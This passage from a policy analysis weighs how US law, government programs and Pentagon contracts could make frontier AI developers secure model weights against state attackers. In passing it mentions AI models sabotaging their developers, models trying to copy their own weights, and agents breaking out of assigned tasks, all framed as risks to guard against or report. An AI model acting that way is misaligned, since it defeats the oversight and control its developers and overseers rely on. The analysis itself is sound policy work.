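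Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Finally, the company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards without collective action. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moved.

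To show how hard the task was, Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible". But the commitment Anthropic changed to a recommendation was for SL4, so the citation does not show that the original commitment was impossible to meet.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI but giving their own views, at first reacted rather negatively but became more positive on a closer reading. They agree that the collective-action problem is real, and prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also note that the company did not lower any existing protection.

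Williams and Freund think Anthropic's promises about future security did become weaker. The old policy set a high standard, with an escape clause that let Anthropic lower it if competitors did not match it, while the new one sets a lower standard that Anthropic will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also think that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

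This is strong evidence that a leading developer will not promise SL4 unilaterally, even if it considers SL4 necessary. It is much weaker evidence that SL4 would have made Anthropic lose its position, because the company never tried it and has an obvious interest in calling an expensive promise unrealistic.

Anthropic wants any SL4 requirement to apply to all relevant frontier developers, but leaves open whether it should be law. It thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would decide which companies must make a case for their safety and whether the case is good enough. National regulation would fit that description. In the meantime, Anthropic would accept voluntary review by auditors and standards bodies.

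A mandate could still lead Anthropic to do more than the law requires. The company has promised that if all competitors with similarly powerful models can show strong safety measures, it will match them and delay its own development if necessary. At present it would have to find out for itself what its rivals are doing, but a regulator that checked every company could supply the evidence.

OpenAI also wants general rules. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the company's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation, which includes a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Since the California and New York laws let each developer choose its own level of security, applying them nationwide would not require developers to withstand state attackers.

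### Keeping a lead and containing dangerous models

Some supporters of state-level security mainly want to preserve the American lead over China, while others mainly want to keep dangerous models away from people who would remove their safeguards. The two aims would lead to different rules. Aschenbrenner has both, since he thinks a lead of a year or two would give American developers time to make advanced AI safe, while a lead of a month or two would force them to rush.

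A rule to preserve the lead would have to start early and protect algorithmic insights as well as weights, while a rule against dangerous copies could concentrate on the weights of finished models. Aschenbrenner argued that companies needed to protect their research methods years before the weights became critical, because they were already developing the methods behind later models. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Legislators trying to preserve the lead would therefore regulate whom companies hire, where those employees work and whom they talk to.

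The two groups also rank attackers differently. People who want to preserve the lead worry most about China's best intelligence units, which points to SL4 or SL5. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the public release of weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could then use them too. Legislators who agreed might settle for a standard below SL4 and spend more effort on preventing leaks. Not everyone concerned with safety would accept this, since Anthropic recommends SL4 for models that could help with new biological weapons.

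The aims of safety and preserving the lead diverge most over foreign developers. Under Anthropic's recommendation, companies in the same credible safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. If China enforced equivalent safeguards, much of the safety case for stopping Chinese spies would disappear, but the case for preserving the lead would be unaffected. Someone writing a safety rule would therefore want Chinese companies to adopt it. Harris and Harris, by contrast, want American security teams to work alongside offensive operations that disrupt rival projects.

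A safety rule would also apply to people who might be considered trustworthy under a national-security rule. Anthropic recommends that once a model reaches the automated-research threshold, developers limit what even the chief executive can do with it and guard against sabotage by the AI.

### What a mandate would have to specify

Congress would first have to decide who sets the standard. Harris and colleagues favored an expert agency. One of them explained in a comment on *On the Gladstone Report* that the numerical licensing thresholds in their plan were only examples, because the field changes too quickly for fixed numbers. The agency would need help from the intelligence services. It could not publish the complete requirements, because some of the relevant defenses are secret, including the standards for stopping spies from reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions. It would probably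 also need clear authority from Congress, since courts are skeptical of agencies that claim sweeping new powers under old laws.

The trigger determines when the law covers a model. A capability threshold concentrates the cost on dangerous models, but it is hard to apply, as Anthropic has found. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models helped with biology, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. It has also revised its definition of automated research twice since February. If crossing a threshold brings expensive obligations, a company also has reason not to announce that it has crossed it, which Williams and Freund report as one of Anthropic's reasons for the new policy. An outside body could run the tests instead. Alternatively, the law could use a simpler measure, such as the computing power used in training, though this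 would include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

The deadline has to allow time for construction. Thiergart and colleagues began their draft standard with facilities, hardware and staff because these take years to plan. If the duty began only when a model could automate research, the developer would have a dangerous model long before it had a secure place to keep it. If the duty began on a fixed date and the technology wasn't ready by then, the regulator would have to halt development or grant waivers. Congress could reduce both risks by requiring companies to prepare by a certain date and to apply full protections when a model crosses the threshold.

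Proof that a developer can withstand state attackers could come from the developer itself, an auditor or a simulated attack. Williams and Freund complain that under its new policy Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework". Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems, sometimes using an employee's login details. A successful attack would show that the defenses were inadequate, but a failed one would be weaker evidence that they were adequate, since a real top-priority operation could have far more people and time.

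Fines would have to be large to matter. The maximum in S. 5616 is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is about 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Suspending a license would be a much stronger threat, because the company would lose time against its competitors. But a company that could lose its license for reporting a break-in would have a reason not to look very hard for one. Penalizing poor defenses, whether or not anyone has stolen anything, would partly avoid this problem.

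Each of these choices depends on whether the law names an attacker to stop or lists controls to install. If it names an attacker, companies can choose their own methods and must keep improving as attackers do. However, they may not know in advance whether they comply, and a court would have to judge whether a hypothetical spy operation would have succeeded.

Controls are easier to check. Thiergart and colleagues have turned SL5 into 43 controls, based on NIST's existing catalog, that an inspector could go through one by one. But a company could install all 43 and still have its weights stolen in a way the list doesn't cover. Lists also go out of date, and Anthropic abandoned fixed lists for future models because it found them "overly rigid".

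Congress could combine a duty to withstand a particular kind of attacker with a list of security controls by defining the attacker in the statute and letting the agency write the list. A company that installed the listed controls would be presumed to comply until a test attack succeeded. It could also replace any control with another that worked as well, as the EU's code allows.

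## The case for public help before any requirement

No developer could obey an order to reach SL5 today, whatever the penalty. In 2025, a year after RAND judged SL5 impossible, Nevo wrote that the United States would still be years away from protecting its models against hostile states even if national security depended on it tomorrow. He and others think the government should first help develop the protections and decide later whether to require anyone to use them.

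Nevo calls the goal "optionality". The tools for raising security quickly, up to SL5, would exist and work, but companies would not have to install them all at once. This avoids much of the dispute over whether security slows research, because the tools can't slow research until companies use them. It also lets the government prepare before people agree on how dangerous a stolen model would be.

### Nevo's program

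The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate a two-to-three-year national effort. Nevo thinks each project would be useful by itself, so agencies would not have to wait for the whole program. In the table, CAISI is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and DARPA is the Defense Department's research agency.

| Area | Project | Agencies |
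|---|---|---|
| Software | Methods for auditing all the code a developer relies on | NSA, with CISA |
| Software | Tools that rewrite insecure code or prove code correct | DARPA |
| Hardware | Transfer of the government's anti-tamper technology to industry | Agencies that hold it; CISA or CAISI for test laboratories |
| Hardware | Research on more secure chips and computing clusters | National Science Foundation and DARPA |
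| Hardware | A map of the AI supply chain, from factory to data center | Commerce Department |
| Personnel | Screening of staff with sensitive access | CISA, with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Personnel | Guidelines and technical help on controlling access | CISA, with CAISI |
| Facilities | Feasibility study | CAISI, Defense and Energy Departments |
| Facilities | Pilot sites, then full-scale sites | Defense or Energy Department |
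| Operations | Quarterly attack exercises | NSA, Cyber Command and CIA |
| Operations | Intelligence on threats to AI companies | Intelligence agencies |

The software projects are meant to deal with codebases too large for people to check by hand. A leading developer's code can run to billions of lines. DARPA already has a program to translate old C code into Rust, which rules out many common memory errors, and Nevo wants to build on it. He also wants DARPA to improve formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, so that companies without specialists can use it.

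The government may already have some of the hardware that companies lack, because it has technology for resisting tampering and for suppressing the stray signals that computers give off. It has kept some of this technology secret, and Nevo wants agencies to license or release it. But foreign engineers could then buy a commercial chip that contained the technology and study it. Nevo also suggests a reserve of critical AI components, similar to the country's Strategic Petroleum Reserve.

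For staff, the government would develop screening that does not slow hiring too much. This might need exceptions to employment law, for which Nevo cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. (Screening by a company is not the same as a security clearance, which only a government can grant.)

The facilities would come in three steps. First, a feasibility study would examine whether existing government or commercial buildings could be converted, what a new one would require and who would have legal authority to run it. The Defense or Energy Department would then fund or build small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. Staff could practice there, and engineers could find design mistakes while they were still cheap to fix. Finally, the government would build full-scale SL5 sites, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It would own the sites and run them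 through partnerships with companies, much as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

This sequence limits how much the government can lose. If the study or the pilot shows that SL5 is impractical, officials can stop before paying for a full-scale site. Under a mandate with a fixed deadline, companies might learn this only after spending heavily to comply.

In an emergency, the pilot sites could also house a model that turns out, after training, to be too dangerous to keep in an ordinary data center. But they would protect the model only from the day it arrived, so a spy who had copied the weights during training would still have them.

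The attackers in the quarterly exercises would use software flaws unknown to the vendor, physical break-ins and deception of employees. Commercial testers cannot reproduce the techniques of a state intelligence service, so companies cannot buy this help. Nevo also comes closest to compulsion here, since he wants the exercises to include "mandating rapid remediation of critical findings". He does not explain what would happen to a company that refused the test or failed to fix the problems it found.

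Nevo leaves open whether adoption should be voluntary, rewarded or required, and would decide later "depending on the need and priority". The program is therefore compatible with a later mandate but would not create one. Government agencies could also use the tools to protect models they had received from companies.

### Why preparation has to start years ahead

The SL5 Task Force has begun part of this work without waiting for a government program, and has about 100 people on the technical side. It aims to make it possible, starting in 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of a decision. The target depends on developers having already done the slow work. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, has said the switch would take three to six months.

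Six months is enough time to move staff and models into an existing secure site, but not to build one. Thiergart and colleagues base their physical requirements on the intelligence agencies' construction rules for rooms that hold classified information. Such rooms need radio shielding, special treatment of the power supply and controlled entrances, which are hard to add to a finished data center. The draft standard also requires each group of machines with direct access to the weights to sit in one facility, and anything too large for its narrow outside connection has to travel on encrypted storage devices. A developer that has spread its training across several sites might have to change how it trains or concentrate its chips in one place, and it would need to know this when choosing land and power supplies.

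Chips have to be planned even further ahead. The task force wants AI chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the server around them or has physical access to the hardware. Current products don't offer this protection. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a secure area in the server's main processor, and the security guarantees of commercial products exclude physical attacks. A chip maker can fix this only by changing the design, so Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to approach manufacturers while the next generation is still being designed. By the time a company decides that it needs SL5, the chips it can buy will have been designed years earlier.

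Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give similar advice about algorithmic insights. They say companies that think they might eventually need the top two levels of protection should plan their buildings, personnel programs and supplier checks now, even if they won't use them for years. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help.

The schedule leaves little margin. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers, the models that most need SL5, by 2028. If both forecasts are right, developers will be able to switch on SL5 at about the time they first need it, or slightly later. A one-year delay to a building or a chip could leave the most valuable models without SL5.

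### What developers want from government

Companies can hire engineers and buy buildings, but they can't see what foreign intelligence services are planning, so threat intelligence is an obvious thing to ask a government for. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the most important projects in AI security. They put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second, partnerships for joint public and private investment sixth, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. RAND could not find such a device in 2024.

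People from frontier developers helped shape these priorities, but the ranking combines their views with those of officials and outside experts, so it is only indirect evidence of what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would ask for. Some of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit if governments adopted the recommendations. The disclosure lists the proposal for investment partnerships among those that could help Irregular, but not the proposal for sharing intelligence.

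The SL5 draft shows in more detail what companies need. Its named contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief and a former holder of the post at Google DeepMind, though none necessarily endorses all of it. The draft describes its staff vetting as the closest a private company can get to government clearances, and leaves open whether that is enough against a top-priority state operation. If it isn't, companies would need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. A statute that required SL5 without providing any of these would make companies responsible for catching spies without giving them the means to do it.

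### What government has supplied

In September 2024, an NSA official told The Washington Times (2024) that the agency was forming a small number of partnerships with frontier developers to share what it knew about states targeting AI.

Congress gave the agency a related task in December 2025. Section 6601 of the FY2026 NDAA, the annual defense act, requires the NSA's director to develop guidance for defending AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The director must identify weaknesses specific to AI, determine which parts of the supply chain and development process would help a rival most, and suggest ways to detect attacks and recover from them. Companies may choose to help write the guidance, and nobody has to follow it. The section sets no deadline and lets the director choose which companies receive the guidance and whether to classify it.

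Two bills from 2025 would have required more. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* that November. The bills' guidance would have had to cover weight protection, staff vetting and measures against espionage, and include detailed, unclassified best practices. The NSA would have reported to Congress within 180 days and again within a year, with a public version. If section 6601 had carried the same deadlines, the final report would be due on December 18, 2026.

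The House bill, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), would have the NSA identify which levels of security, if any, would require "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing advanced AI. The agency would also describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government environment. Congress would learn from this work whether a mandate on private companies could work at all, or whether the government would have to do part of the job. This whole approach depends on that question, which Section 6601 leaves out. The bill's sponsors evidently knew that this part of the bill might alarm the industry, because they added that it would not authorize any regulation.

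The White House came closer to Nevo's program in June 2026. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, better protection for data centers, and security research that companies cannot undertake alone. This covers most of Nevo's list, but the memorandum set no target level of security. It also called for a plan within 90 days to give national security agencies enough computing power, including high-security AI facilities. Those facilities would serve the government's own work, and Congress would still have to fund them.

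The guidance that the NSA has made public in 2026 mostly concerns neighboring problems:

- In March it published advice on the AI supply chain, which CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* describes as covering data, models, software, hardware and outside services.
- In September it joined CISA and the FBI in an advisory on Chinese companies' distillation campaigns, which recommends ways to make distillation harder. A developer could follow all of that advice and still lose its weights to a bribed employee.
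- In October NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break out of their assigned tasks. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.)

The NSA does not appear to have published anything under section 6601 on protecting weights from state theft. It may have given developers classified guidance, which would be useful to them but would not help outsiders judge whether the companies had followed it.

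Nevo's plan faces a further difficulty because it gives CISA a part in four projects. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that the agency was absent from the administration's new AI security project. CISA still helped write the September and October documents, so it remains involved, but someone else may have to lead the work on screening and access.

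Officials seem to prefer helping AI developers without imposing a requirement. In October, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross warned against overregulating AI and urged closer work with industry (Starks 2026, *National cyber director*). On December 8, the NSA said it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

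That statement followed *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which reported that the administration had asked AI companies to pause work on mathematics that could help to break encryption, partly for fear that China would steal it. According to the report, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress in this area. The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down, but *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

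If VandeHei is right, companies had research that officials thought a foreign state might steal, and they had no SL5 site where they could continue it. Nevo wanted to prepare for this situation. One of Nevo's pilot sites could have hosted some of the work, though probably not on the scale the companies thought breaking encryption would require.

### Whether anyone would use the option

Critics can use Nevo's argument about externalities and competition against him. Public research would make SL5 cheaper to build, but working on a sealed network would still slow researchers down every day, so each company would have the same reason as before to wait for its competitors to adopt SL5 first. Under the task force's draft, the developer also decides which of its models need SL5, so a company could avoid the burden by leaving its models off the list.

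Timing makes this worse, because a company that waits until a model is clearly dangerous will then spend up to six months moving it to SL5, and a thief needs to succeed only once in that period. To be safe, the company would have to switch on the protections at least six months early, when the evidence of danger is weakest and delay is easiest to justify. Chip makers also might not redesign a product for customers who say only that they might want the feature someday.

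Supporters of providing public help first can reply that a trigger is useless until there is a workable requirement for it to bring into force. Once a pilot site has operated for a year, Congress would know roughly how much SL5 slows research and which measures survive an attack by the NSA, and could write a rule that companies can follow. The government could also set the level of security at any site it owned without imposing a new duty on anyone, although companies would still have to agree to bring their models there.

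This reply is convincing for SL5 but much less so for SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. The need for public research is a poor reason to delay a requirement that companies could meet with existing technology and enough money. Even for SL5, Congress could pass the requirement now and have it take effect later, for instance once a government red team had tried and failed to break into a working pilot site. Chip makers and builders would then have a reason to expect customers, and no company would have to meet a standard while it was still impossible.

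## Government contracts as a way to impose the requirement

A government can demand better security from the developers it buys from without passing a law that binds every developer. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon, which buys AI models, to write security requirements into its contracts. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the part of the annual defense act that contains this order, comes closer than any other US law to requiring developers to withstand state attackers. Its strictest tier must offer protection "similar" to that of national security systems, the government's networks for intelligence, military command and classified information. But the section sets no deadline for the requirements, and it applies only to companies that choose to contract with the Pentagon.

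### From a statute to a penalty

A statute of this kind instructs the Pentagon, not companies. The Pentagon carries out the instructions by amending its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which specify the clauses that contracting officers put in contracts. A company has no duty until it signs a contract containing the relevant clause.

Someone then has to check whether the company complies. The Pentagon already checks contractors' cybersecurity through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) describes it as a unified assessment model for contractors that handle certain categories of regulated data. Depending on the CMMC level, a company assesses itself, hires an accredited assessor or undergoes a government assessment.

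The main penalty for misstating compliance comes from the False Claims Act. A company that does so knowingly or recklessly to get paid owes three times what the government lost, plus a fine for each false claim. According to Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the Justice Department reached a steady series of settlements in 2025 with contractors that had accepted cybersecurity terms without making the effort to understand and meet them.

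The sums can be far larger than the fines in state AI laws. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers. If a court treated the full price of a $200 million contract as the government's loss, the company would owe triple that, or $600 million, compared with at most $1 million for a violation of California's law. Employees can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone AI that managers had left a serious vulnerability open for months. Someone who knew of such a lapse would have a financial reason to come forward if the company had certified that its systems were secure.

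The False Claims Act punishes false statements, not weak defenses. A company does not commit fraud if it admits that it falls short, though it may lose the contract, or if it installs every required control and a spy still steals its weights. The Act therefore works better when a contract lists specific controls than when it requires the company to withstand a named attacker, because it is much easier to prove that a company lied about encrypting its weights than that it lied about which attackers it could stop.

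### What section 1513 requires

Section 1513 requires the defense secretary to develop a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for AI the Pentagon acquires. The secretary must then amend DFARS, "or take other similar action", to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover supply chains, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting, among other subjects.

The section protects algorithmic insights as well as model weights. Its definition of covered technology includes an AI system the Pentagon has acquired and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. These include source code, model weights, training data, the software that tests whether the system is trustworthy, and "details of any methods and algorithms" behind it.

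The required security must be proportional to the risk to national security or foreign policy if someone steals the technology or tampers with it. This standard is a better fit than the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk for the concerns of people who want to require protection against state attackers, because the standard would cover a rival government that used a stolen model only to speed up its own research.

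The framework must give priority to the most capable systems, which are likely to interest attackers most. The secretary must impose requirements on them designed to reduce the risk from those attackers, up to the tier comparable to national security systems. The text doesn't name a country or a RAND level. But the government secures national security systems largely against foreign intelligence services, so the comparison suggests at least SL4.

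"Similar" is still vague. National security systems range from classified office networks to the systems that control nuclear weapons, and officials could pick an undemanding one as their benchmark. They have a practical reason to do so, because classified networks are separate from the public internet, and a developer that kept its only copies of a model on one could not serve ordinary customers. RAND's sealed SL5 network raises the same problem.

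Other parts of the section also tend to moderate the requirements. Where feasible, the secretary should design the extra requirements for all Pentagon software, although some may apply specifically to highly capable AI. RAND's cap on the data that can leave a server holding weights would need that exception, because such a cap makes sense only for a very large file that a thief must copy almost whole. The requirements must also be "narrowly tailored" to the technology and to what each contractor does with it, so a company that only hosts a model might face different rules from the one that trained it.

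Finally, the secretary must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. Supporters and opponents of a mandate disagree about this tradeoff, and Congress left the decision to the secretary, who is also the customer. A secretary who considered delay the greater danger could write weak requirements and still follow the law.

Even so, section 1513 has advantages over the other texts. It is already law, whereas S. 5616 never passed. Under it, the government sets the requirements and must aim the strictest ones at the most capable attackers, while the California law and the EU's code let developers choose their own security goals, at least initially. The advocacy group ARI included the section in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

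### Progress since the June 2026 deadline

Section 1513 set only one date, a June 16, 2026 deadline for the Pentagon to send the congressional defense committees a status update. The law did not require a public version, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon has sent the update or drafted the framework, though it may have done either privately. A companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required a Pentagon cybersecurity policy for AI by the same date and a report on threats and defenses by August 31.

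Pentagon leaders' public statements suggest that they will give more weight to speed. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a January strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold expect that Congress may have to be persistent to ensure that the Pentagon weighs costs and benefits rigorously.

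The president's June memorandum, NSPM-11, gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". That period ended in early October. The memorandum also called for security partnerships and, according to ML Strategies, includes contract requirements and provisions on vendor accountability. A demanding security clause would slow the adoption of new models unless several vendors already met it.

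New requirements could take years to reach AI developers. CMMC began with a provision in the defense act for fiscal year 2020, which became law in December 2019, and the Pentagon finalized it almost six years later, in the autumn of 2025. At that pace, AI developers would not face the new requirements until late 2031. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* gives a more typical range of two to four years for provisions that depend on new purchasing rules, though some take longer. That range would put the requirements between late 2027 and late 2029, so the automated researchers that OpenAI expects by 2028 could still arrive before them.

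The Pentagon may be able to move faster this time. Section 1513 directs it to extend existing systems such as CMMC and to use NIST's security publications, so it would not have to start from nothing. It could also adopt the SL5 Task Force's draft controls fairly easily, since they follow a NIST catalog. It buys frontier models from only a few companies, whereas CMMC had to suit the entire defense industry. The phrase "other similar action" may let the Pentagon negotiate security terms with each company while it works on a general rule.

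### Reporting rules in the newer bills

Several proposals from 2026 would use defense contracts to get information from developers. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, in June. In October she and Senator Jim Banks proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Vincent describes. In the House, Representative Ronny Jackson offered an amendment to the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

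| Proposal | Companies covered | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4656 | Those that supply the Pentagon with models the defense secretary designates as frontier AI | Report thefts of weights, foreign intrusion attempts and supply-chain compromises within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within 7 days |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Those with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, with some further conditions | Disclose security practices and who has access to the weights, certify at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate, and report incidents on a similar schedule |
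| Jackson amendment | Those that develop, maintain or operate AI for the Pentagon and have access to the models or related systems | Nothing; the Pentagon would issue voluntary guidance on insider threats |

S. 4656 would require contractors to report the theft of weights for any AI model they develop, including models they never sold to the Pentagon. They would also have to report attempted thefts, foreign agents among their staff and cases in which a model tries to copy its own weights. The reports would go to the NSA's AI security center and Cyber Command, among others, and the Pentagon would have a week to notify Congress. Existing contracts would need a clause requiring these reports within 90 days of enactment. This is much faster than the CMMC timeline, presumably because contractors need less time to set up reporting than to improve their security.

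Better reporting would tell officials about some state attacks that companies now keep to themselves. But a company can report only the thefts it notices, and the most capable intelligence services are the hardest to detect. S. 4656 does not require a particular level of security and has no penalty of its own, so enforcement would depend on the usual contract remedies and, if a company lied to get paid, the False Claims Act.

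The 90-day certification in the Banks–Gillibrand bill would make those remedies more useful, since each certification would give investigators a new statement to check against the facts. The bill would also create a risk, because the Pentagon would hold a file on each of its largest AI suppliers showing who can reach the developer's weights, and such a file would be very useful to a foreign recruiter.

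Both the Banks–Gillibrand bill and the Jackson amendment address insider threats at AI developers, which section 1513 does not clearly cover. The section's framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security, which could include developers' employees, but its list of subjects mentions insider threats only in connection with the Pentagon's own workforce. Jackson's amendment would have the Pentagon advise contractors on vetting and monitoring their staff, though it states that they would not have to follow any of the advice.

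The AI provisions in the early House text of the 2027 defense bill dealt mainly with the Pentagon's own use of AI. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposed a program to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, and a framework to deploy new models quickly. In Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks discussed language for the defense bill that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats. The House committee released the final text on December 8, according to Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). That text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a pilot program for automated tools that manage data security in AI systems. Officials would learn more about threats to AI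 from pilots and reporting rules, but these measures would not require a developer to stop any particular attacker.

ARI proposed in May 2026 that the government vet models before federal agencies buy them. This vetting could cover civilian agencies, which section 1513 does not. To protect weights, it would have to examine the developer's defenses as well as the model's behavior. Like licensing at release, it would also come too late to protect the weights during training.

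### How much of a company a clause covers

A security clause would add almost nothing if it covered only the government's copy of the model weights. In May 2026, eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to deploy their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Copies on those networks already have the protection of a national security system, but the developers keep the same models, or very similar ones, in their commercial data centers, where a thief could steal them instead.

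Section 1513 can be read more broadly, because its definition includes components involved in a system's development. That would cover the developer's own weights, code and research records wherever it keeps them. A company that wanted to avoid the cost could point to the words "narrowly tailored" and to the section's stated purpose of reducing risks to the Pentagon from using AI. It could argue that a theft from a commercial data center does not make the Pentagon's copy less safe to use. The Pentagon would probably have to settle which reading applies in the rule or the contract.

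Even the broad reading leaves out models the Pentagon has not acquired. The clause would not apply to the weights of a developer's newest model, however much a rival state wanted them, until the Pentagon bought the model. Successive models share methods and code, so a clause that covered these for an older model would also give the next one some indirect protection.

The section also leaves a gap for models sold through another company. It covers companies that have a contract "or other agreement" with the Pentagon, so if the Pentagon buys access to a model from a cloud provider, the provider is covered but the developer may not be. The purchasing rule could close this gap by requiring contractors to pass the security terms on to their suppliers.

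Crowell & Moring thinks the requirements could become a de facto standard outside defense because the Pentagon buys so much. This is plausible for measures that a company finds easier to apply everywhere, such as background checks or better logging. It is much less likely for SL5. If the Pentagon required a company to put weights on a sealed network, the company would build one for the Pentagon and keep serving everyone else from its ordinary data centers.

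Congress could avoid most of these problems by making the condition apply to the whole company. A developer could then sell to the Pentagon only if it protected every model above a certain capability, including unreleased ones, at SL4. This would work much like a general mandate for companies that wanted Pentagon contracts, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to refuse them.

### Bargaining power on each side

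A developer can turn down a contract, and the sums so far would make this fairly easy. Each of the four 2025 contracts could pay at most $200 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing every two days in the third quarter of 2026. That is also about 1 percent of the cost of a $20 billion secure site, and Nevo expected full-scale SL5 sites to cost tens of billions. No company would build one just to keep a contract of that size. The Pentagon could pay more in return for better security, and the contract would then subsidize the security as well as require it.

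The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far the government and a developer can each go when they disagree. The dispute was over limits Anthropic placed on the military's use of its Claude models, particularly for some kinds of surveillance and warfare, not over the company's security. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). It also barred the company from military contracts and designated it a "supply-chain risk", a label that more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting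 of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost its challenge to the designation in September.

A developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms may therefore lose more than a contract, and it cannot count on the courts to help. Yet Anthropic did not give in, and the dispute was still going on in October. It has continued to train some of the world's most capable models and spend heavily on computing, so a leading developer can evidently manage without military customers.

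The Pentagon was able to do without Anthropic too. Its May agreements gave it several other suppliers, so no single company can veto a security clause. A company that already has good security might welcome the clause as a way to beat its competitors. Freshfields says that contractors that invested early in meeting the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity rules gained a competitive edge. Imposing the requirement by contract works as long as at least a few leading developers can meet the standard at a tolerable cost. If the Pentagon asked for SL5 today, no developer could meet it, and the Pentagon would have to waive the requirement or go without frontier models.

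When the Pentagon excludes a company, it also loses the ability to impose security requirements on that company by contract. A foreign intelligence service would be just as interested in Anthropic's weights as before. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry at certain capability thresholds, so it might have accepted a security clause more readily than some of the companies that replaced it. A general law would apply to Anthropic whether or not the Pentagon bought its models.

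## Liability, insurance and disclosure instead of a set standard

When the government requires security by contract, officials still choose the level of security. Some lawyers and policy writers would rather let developers choose it and bear the consequences. People harmed by a stolen model could sue the company that lost it, insurers would charge more to companies with weak defenses, and companies would have to disclose to officials, investors and customers how well they were protecting their models.

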